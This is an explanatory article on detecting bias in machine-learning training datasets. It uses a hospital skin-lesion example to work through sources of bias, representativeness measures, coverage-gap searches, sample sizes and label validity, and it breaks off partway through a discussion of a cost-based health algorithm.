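# Detecting bias in training datasets and choosing data that suit their use

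## What does it mean for a training dataset to be biased?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of written rules. The examples make up the training dataset, which may hold loan files, X-rays, photographs of faces or billions of web pages. A model learns whatever patterns the examples contain, including those caused by gaps and mistakes in the data. People call the dataset biased when those faults are systematic, usually in a way that leaves some group worse off. The word covers several kinds of fault, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

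### How a model learns from examples

Suppose a hospital wants to help family doctors decide which patients with a suspicious mole should see a dermatologist. Its skin clinic has stored 10,000 photographs over the years. The developers label each one "refer" if the patient's record shows a skin-cancer diagnosis within a year of the photograph, and "do not refer" if it shows none. Where the record is unclear, a clinic doctor decides from the photograph.

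The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training program runs a photograph through the formula, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the formula also gives usable answers for new photographs. Nobody supplies a definition of melanoma, so all the information the model gets about it comes from how pixels and labels match in the training data.

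Developers train a model on only part of their data. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a loan dataset of 1,000 people, split into 600 examples for training, 100 for validation and 300 for testing. Split in the same proportions, the hospital's 10,000 photographs would give 6,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. Developers use the training data to fit the model's parameters and the validation data to compare versions of the model and keep the best. They hold back the test data until the end, then use the finished model's score on those data to estimate how well it will do on new patients.

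That estimate has a weakness because all three portions come from the same clinic. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 photographs show dark skin, so about 90 land in the test set. If the model gets 95% of the other 2,910 test photographs right but only 60% of those 90, its overall score is still just under 94%. Suresh and Guttag describe a similar problem in face analysis. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test collections, so scores on those collections hid how badly commercial products did on dark-skinned women.

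### What people mean by "bias"

The word "bias" started out neutral. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace it from an Old French term for a slant, through the game of bowls, where it meant the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve, to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who used it for the difference between an estimate and the true value. A dataset is biased in something close to Fisher's sense when it differs systematically from the target population, the people on whom the system will be used. If 20% of the hospital's patients have dark skin but only 3% of its photographs show dark skin, the dataset has a statistical gap that anyone can find by comparing the two figures.

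A dataset can also be biased because of systematic errors in its recorded values. The clinic could photograph a perfectly representative sample of its patients and still record the wrong label more often for some of them than for others. Random errors mostly make what the model learns less precise, but when the errors for one group tend in the same direction, the model learns to make those errors too.

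Bias also has an everyday sense, unfair treatment. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a biased computer system as one that discriminates "systematically and unfairly" against some people in favour of others. Counting photographs cannot establish unfairness, because a statistical gap need not be unfair to anyone. The clinic's photographs may well under-represent left-handed people, but this harms nobody because handedness has no bearing on moles. A decision can also treat people unjustly even when the records behind it are accurate and have no gaps.

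Researchers often don't say which sense of "bias" they mean. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from four leading venues and found that 155 gave no working definition of the word beyond what their formulas measured.

A much wider survey shows that "bias" has several meanings in research on artificial intelligence. For *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues ran a topic model, a statistical method that groups documents by the words they share, on the abstracts of 6,520 articles that mention bias. They arrived at 18 topics, only some of which concern discrimination by race or sex. In work on tuning neural networks, a bias is one of the network's adjustable parameters. In magnetic resonance imaging, it is a smooth distortion that spoils the scan. Computer-vision researchers deliberately build in a "center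 bias" because people tend to look at the middle of a picture, and designers of search algorithms use bias to steer the search towards promising answers.

Jarrahi and colleagues conclude that the field needs a more cohesive understanding of bias. Some of the variety they found is surely because they searched for the word itself, which has several unrelated meanings. Correcting bias in MRI scans, for example, has nothing to do with fighting discrimination. The trouble comes from meanings that are similar enough to be confused. One of the 18 topics treats bias as class imbalance, where one answer is much rarer than the other. The hospital has that problem too, as most moles are harmless, and its developers could fix it by showing the model extra pictures of cancers. They could then report that they had dealt with bias in the data, even though they had done nothing for patients with dark skin.

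### Where bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm in a system's life, from the state of the world before anyone collects data to someone acting on an output. Two of them, learning bias and evaluation bias, mostly concern how developers optimise and score a model. The other five directly concern the data or their use, and the hospital could face all of them.

Even perfectly sampled and measured data can lead a model to do harm because of how the world is or was, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. For example, Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues note in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of 37 earlier reviews, that melanoma is less common among Black patients but their survival is substantially worse. A hospital short of appointments might use a model to prioritise the patients who would gain most from a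 referral, measuring gain by how long past patients lived afterwards. If patients from the poorest streets had died sooner because they waited longer and had no transport to follow-up visits, the model would give their neighbours the lowest priority, even though every record was correct.

Sampling is the most familiar source of bias. The photographs show only people who reached the skin clinic, and those people differ from a family doctor's patients. Suresh and Guttag call the result representation bias, and point out that even a perfect sample can produce it. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a faithful sample of that population contains few of them, so the model has little to learn from. Dermatology has the same problem with dark skin. In *Lesion identification and malignancy prediction from clinical dermatological images*, fewer than 2% of the images showed dark skin,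 and the researchers noted that this might reflect the task itself, since skin cancer is more common in lighter skin. If so, the sample might be representative of skin-cancer patients and still have poor coverage, meaning too few examples of a group that matters.

Sollis and colleagues identified 35 public skin-image datasets and found that more than 70% of the contributors came from North America, Europe or Oceania. Only three datasets recorded skin tone. Models seem to perform worse on darker skin. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports a pooled difference of 0.07 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means that every cancer ranks above every harmless lesion. This difference is consistent with an effect of unbalanced training data, though a pooled difference cannot isolate the cause.

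A less obvious sampling problem arises when the correct label is known only for some people. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) call this "selective labels" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. For example, a bank finds out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it granted the loan. The hospital has the same problem, because laboratory confirmation exists only for moles that a doctor decided to biopsy.

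Measurement introduces bias when what the dataset records differs from what people care about. The hospital wants to know whether a patient has cancer, which is the construct, but its records show only whether someone diagnosed cancer. Suresh and Guttag warn that some groups have higher rates of missed diagnosis, so this stand-in can be less accurate for them. A patient whose cancer the clinic missed enters the dataset as "do not refer", and the model learns to miss similar patients. How often things are measured can also differ. A factory that inspects one site more often than the rest will log more errors there, whether or not its workers make more.

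Suresh and Guttag class faulty labelling as measurement bias, but it deserves separate attention when a person assigns the label by eye. The clinic doctor who settles the unclear cases may have trained mostly on pictures of light skin and may misjudge dark skin more often. Careful annotators can also disagree. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of a customer review that describes a late delivery and very helpful service. One annotator marks it negative, another positive and another neutral, depending on what each values. If most of a project's annotators share one outlook, the labels that reflect it become the dataset's correct answers.

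Aggregation bias comes from fitting one rule to groups that need different ones. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* reports that malignant lesions look different on different skin tones and parts of the body. A colour change that suggests cancer on a pale forearm may therefore be a poor guide on a dark sole. A flexible model could learn both patterns, given enough examples of each, but developers can hardly check that it has done so if nobody recorded skin tone or body site. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin examination through a magnifying lens, notes that it is hard to tell whether reported differences come from pigmentation or from the mix of lesions, the body site, the imaging technique, or the sampling.

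The last of these entry points is reuse in a new setting, where a dataset that suited its original setting may no longer fit. Suresh and Guttag observe that data representative of Boston may not suit Indianapolis, or even Boston thirty years later. They treat a change of purpose separately, as deployment bias. For example, courts have used scores built to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences. If the hospital turned its tool into a phone app, patients would take their own pictures in bad light, of spots no doctor had selected. Sollis and colleagues report that models for specialists, using magnified images, caught between 82% and 91% of melanomas in pooled estimates, while self-screening phone apps caught anywhere from 0% to 98% of cancers. The apps are different products, so the setting does not explain the whole difference, but these figures give no support for assuming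 that clinic results carry over to home use.

### Why more data cures some faults and not others

Suresh and Guttag open with two colleagues who face seemingly similar problems. A medical researcher finds that a model for detecting heart attacks misses more cases in women, and improves it by adding records of women who had heart attacks. A co-worker finds that a model for rating job applicants from their résumés underrates women. Adding data on more women doesn't help, because the labels are human ratings and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

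In their notation, *X* is the true characteristics of the people in a population, and *Y* is the true answers about them. A sampling function *s* selects the people in the dataset. The function *r* maps *X* to the recorded features *X′*, and *t* maps *Y* to the recorded labels *Y′*. The model learns a rule from *X′* to *Y′*, although the goal is a rule from *X* to *Y*. Collecting more data changes only *s*. This helped with the heart attacks because *s* had left out women, but it failed with the résumés because the fault was in *t*, which also produced the labels for the new examples.

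Historical bias arises earlier, in *X* and *Y* themselves, so more data of the same kind will usually reproduce it. Suresh and Guttag allow one exception, in which developers deliberately over-sample or under-sample so that the dataset no longer reflects the world that produced it. This requires someone to decide what world the dataset should reflect instead.

### False to the world, or true to an unfair one

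The sources of bias fall into two kinds, which Mitchell and colleagues call statistical and societal bias. Data are statistically biased when they misrepresent the world, because they leave people out or record them wrongly, and societally biased when they accurately represent a world that is itself unfair. Mitchell and colleagues argue that perfect measurements of crime would be free of statistical bias but would still carry societal bias, because crime rates reflect the society that produced them, including its choice of what counts as a crime. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of redlining, the American practice of refusing mortgages in neighbourhoods marked out by race. Redlining changed where people live, so even a perfectly accurate housing register today records its effects. If the register also missed some households more than others, that would be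 a separate, statistical bias.

Tests can find falsehood where a better record exists to check against, such as a census for the sample or a biopsy for the label, but no record shows how the world ought to be. Whether to measure bias against the real world or an ideal one therefore depends on the use and can't be settled by calculation. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, give the example of a model that predicts less schooling for people from developing countries. If statistics confirm the prediction, the model is unbiased measured against the real world but biased measured against an ideal one in which origin makes no difference. They note that most research on machine-learning bias uses the ideal. For their own study of how language models portray countries in the UN Security Council, they use the real world because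 nobody expects all countries to vote alike.

This division is harder to apply in practice, because the truth behind the records is often unknown. Suppose the hospital's files show half as much skin cancer in one district as in another. The people there may really have less of it, or their doctors may miss more of it. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) calls the assumption that the files are accurate "what you see is what you get". Formally, the distortion between the true attributes and the observed ones is assumed to be at most some tiny number ε, say 0.01. Nobody can observe the true attributes directly, so this remains an assumption about the world. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that the type of bias in a dataset may depend on moral worldviews and on assumptions about how the data came about. The hospital should leave the labels alone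 if it assumes the district really has less skin cancer, but send dermatologists there and relabel if it assumes doctors are missing cases.

### One dataset, several uses

Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias is not an objective property of a system and only has meaning relative to a goal or a reference. That may go too far for plain errors, since labeling a cancer "harmless" is wrong whatever the purpose, but it is true of samples. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes an algorithm that was trained mainly on images of East Asian skin and performed poorly on White American patients. Those images were a bad choice for an American clinic but could still suit one in Seoul.

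Whether the hospital's 10,000 photographs are suitable also depends on their use. They may suit a tool that helps the clinic's own dermatologists sort their existing patients. It is doubtful that they suit a tool for family doctors, because the patients photographed had already been judged to need a specialist. If the hospital wants to learn whom its clinic has failed to reach, it needs to examine the skew in the photographs, and "correcting" that skew would destroy the evidence. Similarly, the survival records would do harm in a model that ranks patients for appointments, but the same records, unaltered, could show the hospital which streets most need a bus to the clinic.

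## Do the data represent the people the system will be used on?

The hospital took its 10,000 photographs at a skin clinic, but it wants a tool for family doctors. Before measuring how well the photographs fit that use, someone has to decide whose patients the tool will be used on, where to get reliable figures about them, and which of their traits matter. Statistical tests can't answer these questions, and different answers can make the same photographs fail a test they would otherwise pass.

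### Population, reference figures and traits

The target population is everyone who will show a family doctor a suspicious mole. The doctors' own appointment records would be a better reference for its make-up than the census, if they list the relevant traits. The census is free and thorough, but it counts residents, and older people presumably bring in more moles than younger ones, so a sample that matched the census on age would be younger than the actual patients. Sometimes no reference exists. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

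No sample can match a population on every trait at once, because matching every combination of traits would take the whole population. Somebody therefore has to choose which traits to match, and that choice can leave people out. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, give the example of *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Its researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They picked one with few Black and foreign-born residents, then excluded the Black residents from their results. For moles, the traits to match should surely include skin tone, age, part of the body and type of camera. Income might belong there too, if poorer patients come in later with larger lesions.

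### What "representative" can mean

People use the word "representative" in different ways. When the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed representative sampling in 1895, he meant that the sample should be an "approximate miniature" of the population, with every group at its true share. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the sampling method instead. Under his definition, a survey could deliberately over-sample a small group, as long as the statistician knew everyone's chance of selection and could weight the answers to compensate. More recently, the researchers Buolamwini and Raji have called a dataset "user-representative" if it represents every subgroup of users equally.

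These definitions lead to different datasets. If three groups make up 60%, 25% and 15% of the population, a 10,000-record miniature of that population has 6,000, 2,500 and 1,500 records from them. A dataset of the same size with equal representation has about 3,333 from each. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can rarely be used on its own and should come with a statement of what it means and for whom.

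In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) reduce the different meanings of "representative" to three that can be measured: reflection, where the sample matches the population's proportions; coverage, where it spans the population's variety; and representatives, where single records stand for typical members of a group. They reviewed 140 papers that introduced datasets at two conferences in 2021. Coverage was a more common aim than reflection, appearing in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other, compared with 14% and 31% for reflection. Twelve papers asserted without support that their data were representative.

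Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also compared the two main aims, using census records of 195,665 working Californians. They fitted models that predict income from age, education, working hours and other traits, each on a sample of about 31,300 people. A proportional sample matched the state's mix of age, sex and race, while a coverage sample favoured people with unusual combinations of traits. On other Californians, the model fitted to the proportional sample did slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.79 against 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. The model fitted to the coverage sample gave more similar predictions for White and Native American people who had the same income. It also had lower errors in 41 of 50 other places (49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average improvement of 4%.

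A large dataset can still have poor coverage. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, a guide to a software toolkit for checking datasets, points out that 100,000 images taken in one place on one afternoon may have far worse coverage than 5,000 collected across varied conditions.

### Comparing shares with the population

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, split 7,200, 2,000 and 800 between the three groups above. The usual check is the chi-square goodness-of-fit test. For each group, take the difference between the observed count and the expected count, square it, and divide by the expected count. Then add up the results:

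χ² = (7,200 − 6,000)²/6,000 + (2,000 − 2,500)²/2,500 + (800 − 1,500)²/1,500 = 240 + 100 + 327 = 667

With three groups, this figure would exceed 5.99 in only 5% of random samples from the population. A result of 667 practically rules out chance.

A large chi-square doesn't necessarily mean a large gap, because the statistic also grows with the number of records. With the same shares of 72%, 20% and 8%, 100 records would give a chi-square of 6.7, just above the threshold for failing, and 50 records would give 3.3, which passes. A very large dataset can fail over a gap too small to matter. A million records split 60.2%, 24.9% and 14.9% would give a chi-square of 17 and fail decisively.

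Total variation distance measures the gap alone. Add up the absolute differences between the dataset's shares and the population's, and halve the total:

½ × (|0.72 − 0.60| + |0.20 − 0.25| + |0.08 − 0.15|) = 0.12

So 12% of the records would have to change group for the shares to match, whether there are 100 records or 10,000. DataEval also adjusts for the number of records in a related measure, Cramér's V, by dividing chi-square by that number before taking a square root. It also requires at least five records in every cell of the table, because the chi-square approximation is unreliable below that.

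For traits like age, grouping people into bands loses information. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measures that compare whole distributions, such as the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of soil. If a dataset's age distribution had the same shape as the population's but was shifted three years older, the distance would be three years.

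The chi-square result is of limited use for a dataset like the hospital's, because it tests whether random sampling could explain the gap, and the records are already known not to be a random sample. The size of the gap is more useful, but measuring it by total variation distance can hide the absence of a small group. If a dataset omits a group that makes up 1% of the population, the distance may be only 0.01. Dividing each group's share of the data by its share of the population reveals the omission. In the example, the smallest group has 8% of the records but makes up 15% of the population, so it has about half the records it would have in a proportional sample.

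### Comparing photographs and text

Counting each group's share of a dataset requires a record of each person's group, which many photographs and documents lack. Developers can instead test whether a model can tell the dataset from a reference sample. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The hospital might take 5,000 of its clinic photographs, collect 5,000 from family doctors, and label each one by its source. It would then shuffle them, train a classifier on 8,000 to predict the source, and measure its accuracy on the remaining 2,000.

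If the two sources have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy will be near 50%, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4 × 2,000)), or about 1.1 percentage points. An accuracy above roughly 51.8% would then happen by luck less than 5% of the time.

When the two samples are the same size, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ plus half the total variation distance. In the example with three groups, the best rule is to guess "dataset" for anyone in the largest group and "reference" for everyone else. This rule is right for 72% of the dataset and 40% of the reference sample, an average of 56%, which is 0.5 + 0.12/2. An accuracy of 56% on photographs therefore suggests a distance of at least 0.12, give or take sampling error. The distance could be larger, because a real classifier may miss differences that a better one would find. For the same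 reason, a score near 50% could mean either that the samples are similar or that the classifier is weak.

According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), the classifier test is unsuitable for small datasets because it can't use the whole sample to calculate the result, and it is prone to miss real differences. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, a test on 200 held-out examples will detect the difference only about 41% of the time. With 1,000 examples, this rises to 94%. In their own trials, the method did very well with fewer than 400 held-out examples, but they were telling apart research papers on different subjects, which is a large difference.

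A high score is harder to interpret. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three huge web image collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, a picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. As a control, they drew several "datasets" from one collection. The network could then tell them apart only by memorising individual pictures, which became unworkable as the samples grew. The three collections therefore do differ systematically, but the score doesn't show how.

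*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) traced much of the accuracy to image size. Pictures in the three collections tend to have different original sizes, and resizing them to a common format leaves faint marks. Saleknia and Sabokrou showed trained classifiers 1,000 computer-generated textures with no subject, made at a size common in DataComp. The classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When a program instead grouped real pictures by content, without knowing where they came from, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, compared with 84–87% for the trained classifiers.

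Saleknia and Sabokrou take this to mean that the collections have much the same content, but the 47% probably understates how much they differ. A program of this kind groups pictures by whatever varies most, perhaps separating beaches from kitchens, and two collections can include the same subjects in different proportions. A simple classifier trained on the same content features still reached 67%.

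The hospital should expect a similar problem. If the clinic uses a magnifying camera and the family doctors use phones, a classifier could tell their photographs apart with 95% accuracy even if the patients didn't differ at all. Its developers can resize and compress both sets in the same way, then look at the photographs that the classifier placed most confidently. If those all show a ruler or the glow of a lighting ring, the score reflects equipment. That difference still matters because the finished tool will have to work on the phone photographs.

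A low score wouldn't settle questions of fairness either, because social bias, as Liu and He point out, can exist inside a single dataset.

### Finding missing combinations

A dataset can have plenty of women and plenty of people over 60 but hardly any women over 60. Checking every combination of traits soon becomes impractical, because 13 yes-or-no traits, any of which can be left unspecified, give about 1.6 million combinations. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes a way to find the combinations with too few people without checking every one.

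A pattern fixes some traits and leaves the rest open, as in "dark skin, any sex, any age". It is uncovered if fewer records match it than a chosen threshold. An uncovered pattern is *maximal* if removing any one of its conditions gives a pattern with enough records. Maximal uncovered patterns are the broadest gaps in the data, so the narrower gaps inside them don't need to be listed.

Their smallest example has five records with three yes-or-no traits. With traits from the hospital, it looks like this:

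| Patient | Skin | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | woman | under 60 |
| 2 | light | man | 60 or over |
| 3 | light | man | under 60 |
| 4 | light | woman | 60 or over |
| 5 | light | man | 60 or over |

In this example, the threshold is one record. The search starts with the pattern that has no conditions, which all five patients match. It then tries each single condition and counts five patients with light skin, none with dark skin, three men, two women, two people under 60 and three aged 60 or over. Dark skin is uncovered, so the search records it as a maximal gap. It also discards the eight narrower patterns that include dark skin, such as "dark-skinned women", because they can't match more records than the broader pattern.

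Each of the eight remaining patterns with two conditions has at least one patient, as does each of the four full descriptions of a light-skinned patient. After counting 19 of the 27 possible patterns, the search ends with only one gap, the absence of patients with dark skin.

If we raise the threshold to two, men, women and both age bands still pass on their own. But there is only one man under 60, one woman under 60 and one woman of 60 or over, so the search also reports these three combinations, which checking one trait at a time would miss.

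Asudeh and colleagues also offer a search that works upwards from the most detailed patterns, and one that moves down until it finds a gap, then back up to the broadest version of that gap. None of their searches is fast in every case, because the list of gaps can be very long. In their worst-case example, 20 records with 20 yes-or-no traits can have 184,776 maximal gaps. In practice, someone who knows the subject has to go through the list, remove impossible combinations such as pregnant men, and decide which of the remaining gaps matter.

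They tried the method on records of 6,889 people scored by COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. With a threshold of ten records, each value of sex, age, race and marital status had enough records on its own, but combinations of values left 65 maximal gaps. Of these, 19 involved just two traits. For example, the dataset had only two widowed Hispanic people, both repeat offenders, so a model could easily learn to predict that all such people reoffend.

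To test whether gaps in the data reduce accuracy, Asudeh and colleagues trained a model with different numbers of Hispanic women in its data and tested it on 20 other Hispanic women. With none in the training data, the model was right for fewer than half of the 20, although its overall accuracy was 76%. Its results improved as they added Hispanic women, with smaller gains after about 40. The trend is believable, but each person in a test of 20 accounts for five percentage points of accuracy, so the experiment is a weak basis for any exact threshold.

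One new record can help fill several gaps, so filling them all takes fewer records than filling each gap separately. For example, a widowed Hispanic woman over 60 would count towards both "widowed Hispanic people" and "widowed people over 60". Finding the smallest set of additions is computationally hard, so Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly chooses the profile that fills the largest number of remaining gaps.

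For photographs without recorded traits, DataEval converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together, and then looks for images with few neighbours. One version of this check flags a fixed percentage of images as the most isolated, so it will always flag some, however good the dataset. A more serious limitation is that the check can only flag images the dataset contains. If every photograph was taken by day, there is no isolated night photograph to flag. Comparing the dataset with a reference sample can reveal such gaps.

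### How many examples does a group need?

Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about 30 records per group and an older survey guideline of 20 to 50. These numbers are far too small for many of the questions people ask about a group.

Suppose the hospital wants to know the tool's sensitivity for patients with dark skin, meaning the proportion of their cancers it catches. It expects about 0.80 and wants an estimate within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives the number of cancers needed:

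1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246

Only patients who have cancer count towards sensitivity. If 5% of the photographs show cancer, finding 246 cases takes about 4,900 photographs of dark skin. Thirty photographs would contain one or two cancers. Even 30 cancers would leave a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell a good tool from a poor one.

The hospital has 300 photographs of dark skin, about 90 of them in its test set. If cancer occurs at the same rate in this group, those 90 contain four or five cases. If dark skin continued to make up 3% of its photographs, the hospital would need about 164,000 photographs in all to test the system properly on this group, so it would do better to seek out patients with dark skin. Comparing two groups requires even more cases. To estimate the difference between their sensitivities within 5 percentage points, the hospital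 would need about 492 cancers in each group.

These are the numbers needed to test a model. The number of training examples it needs depends on how quickly its errors fall as more are added.

### How group sizes affect error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for this. For a group *g* with *n_g* training examples, in a dataset of *n* examples altogether:

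error in group *g* ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The σ part shrinks only with more examples from the group. The τ part shrinks with more examples from any group, because some of what a model learns from one group applies to others. The δ part is error that no amount of similar data will remove. The exponents *p* and *q* determine how quickly error falls as examples are added.

From this, they calculate that average error across the population is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population. When the groups are equally hard to learn, this gives small groups a larger share of the training data than of the population, because an extra example reduces error more for a group with few examples than for one with thousands.

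The table shows the effect in the three-group example, with *p* = 1 and the same σ for every group. It includes only the part of the error that depends on a group's own examples, in units of σ²/*n*.

| Split of the training data | Shares (%) | Population average | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 72, 20, 8 | 3.96 | 12.50 |
| Proportional | 60, 25, 15 | 3.00 | 6.67 |
| Equal | 33, 33, 33 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
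| Lowest average | 47, 30, 23 | 2.76 | 4.29 |

Under these assumptions, equal-sized groups do as well on average as groups sized in proportion to the population, and they cut the smallest group's figure by more than half. The case for matching the population's proportions exactly therefore looks rather weak.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five real datasets, including photographs of skin lesions grouped by the patient's age. In the skin lesion data, examples from younger patients barely reduced the error for patients aged 55 and over, though examples from the older patients did reduce it for the younger ones. The fitted exponents for the two groups were only 0.20 and 0.13. With an exponent of 0.20, doubling a group's examples reduces the part of the error that depends on them by 13%, and the best split in the three-group example moves back to about 56%, 27% and 18%, close to proportional.

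Rolf and colleagues' more robust finding was that average error often barely changes across a wide range of mixes, while the errors of individual groups change a lot. Developers may therefore be able to reduce errors for a badly served group without increasing them much for everyone else. However, developers should be wary of using a small pilot to calculate the best mix. When Rolf and colleagues repeated such a pilot ten times with book reviews of two genres, the recommended share of one genre in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

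The California experiment seems to contradict the formula, because the proportional sample had the lower average error. This is probably because the formula assumes that other people's data can only help. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard fitted one straight-line rule to everyone, so giving extra weight to unusual people probably made the rule fit the majority less well. Their coverage sample also gave small groups much more than a modest boost.

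*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) argues that giving an under-represented group a larger share of the training data does not always benefit that group. It relates the effect to how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation of the data, and reports that this matches results across varied datasets and models. If so, the hospital could examine how a model represents light and dark skin before paying for thousands of new photographs. The paper warns that estimates of separability from small samples can be wrong, and that organisations could misuse them as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

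### What the counts miss

Comparing each group's share of the dataset with its share of the population works only for recorded traits. If the files don't record disability, the dataset can pass every check and still leave out people who can't hold still for a photograph. The same problem arises when race or skin tone isn't recorded. A dataset that matches the population on recorded traits may not match it on others. The statistician Margaret Hogg argued that only a random sample allows anyone to reason from tested traits to "representativeness where no test is possible", and the hospital's photographs are not a random sample of any population.

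Reference figures also go out of date. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s offered Black customers two-thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium, citing death rates from sources that included the 1870 census, taken five years after slavery ended. Campaigners argued that the figures couldn't represent people living in freedom, let alone their future. Even a new housing estate or a switch to phone appointments could change who sends photographs to a mole clinic within a year. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend continuing to monitor a system in use, since no one can foresee every change.

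Finally, a dataset can include each group in the right proportion and still have worse data for some groups than for others. The hospital might increase its photographs of dark skin from 300 to 2,000, to match the 20% of its patients who have dark skin. If 1,700 of these come from repeat visits by 100 people, the photographs will be much less varied than their number suggests. Many may also be too dark or blurred to show a lesion's edge. And if doctors have biopsied fewer of these moles, more of the photographs will have labels based on guesses.

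## Are the labels equally right for every group?

Suppose the hospital compares 100 labels for patients with light skin and 100 for patients with dark skin against later biopsies, and finds ten errors in each set. The labels are 90% accurate for both groups. But the errors for light skin are five missed cancers and five false alarms, while those for dark skin are nine missed cancers and one false alarm. A model trained on these labels would learn to refer too few patients with dark skin, and comparing accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

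ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report (TR 104 180) from a European standards body, has a formula for each side of this problem:

label accuracy = correct labels / labels checked × 100%

mean bias = (1/n) × Σ (observed value − true value)

If "refer" counts as 1 and "do not refer" as 0, the mean bias is (5 − 5)/100 = 0 for light skin and (1 − 9)/100 = −0.08 for dark skin. Developers need to calculate both figures separately for each group, and for that they need the true values, which they rarely have. ETSI concedes that true accuracy is often impossible to calculate for data about people, since checking someone's income, for example, would require their tax records.

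### What a label stands in for

Even a height measured with a ruler contains some error. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, write each measurement as the true height plus an error, ĥ = h + ε. If the errors are random, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But on dating websites, men exaggerate their heights more often than women and by more, so averaging a million profiles would still overstate men's heights by more than women's.

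Health need, teaching ability and creditworthiness are constructs, which nobody can observe directly, so people infer them from something they can record. The inference always rests on an assumption, such as "patients who need more care cost more". Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms blamed on algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its proxy, and that developers miss the mismatch because they treat the two as the same thing.

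Social scientists examine such assumptions by assessing construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and stress that it is a matter of degree. The table applies these aspects to the hospital's label, a skin-cancer diagnosis within a year of the photograph.

| Aspect | Question about the label |
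|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the labels look plausible to a dermatologist? |
| Content validity | Does a diagnosis depend only on having cancer, or also on coming back to the clinic? |
| Convergent validity | Do the labels agree with a trusted measure, such as biopsy results? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they follow something they shouldn't, such as distance from the clinic? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts nobody used to make them, such as later deaths from melanoma? |
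| Hypothesis validity | Do they fit what is already known, for example that risk rises with age? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to patients when the hospital acts on them? |

Agreement between two measures is weak evidence that either is accurate if both share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS's reoffending scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that also count arrests, but that agreement wouldn't show that any of the tools measure crime accurately.

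A label also needs to be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results if the thing being measured hasn't changed. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness, and 96 the next year. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The same questions apply when software supplies the judgements. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses this framework to examine language models that grade text.

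### When cost stood in for sickness

The best-known case of a bad stand-in comes from American health care. Health systems there run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so software scores patients to find those who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

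The study used a large academic hospital's records for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs for the next. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

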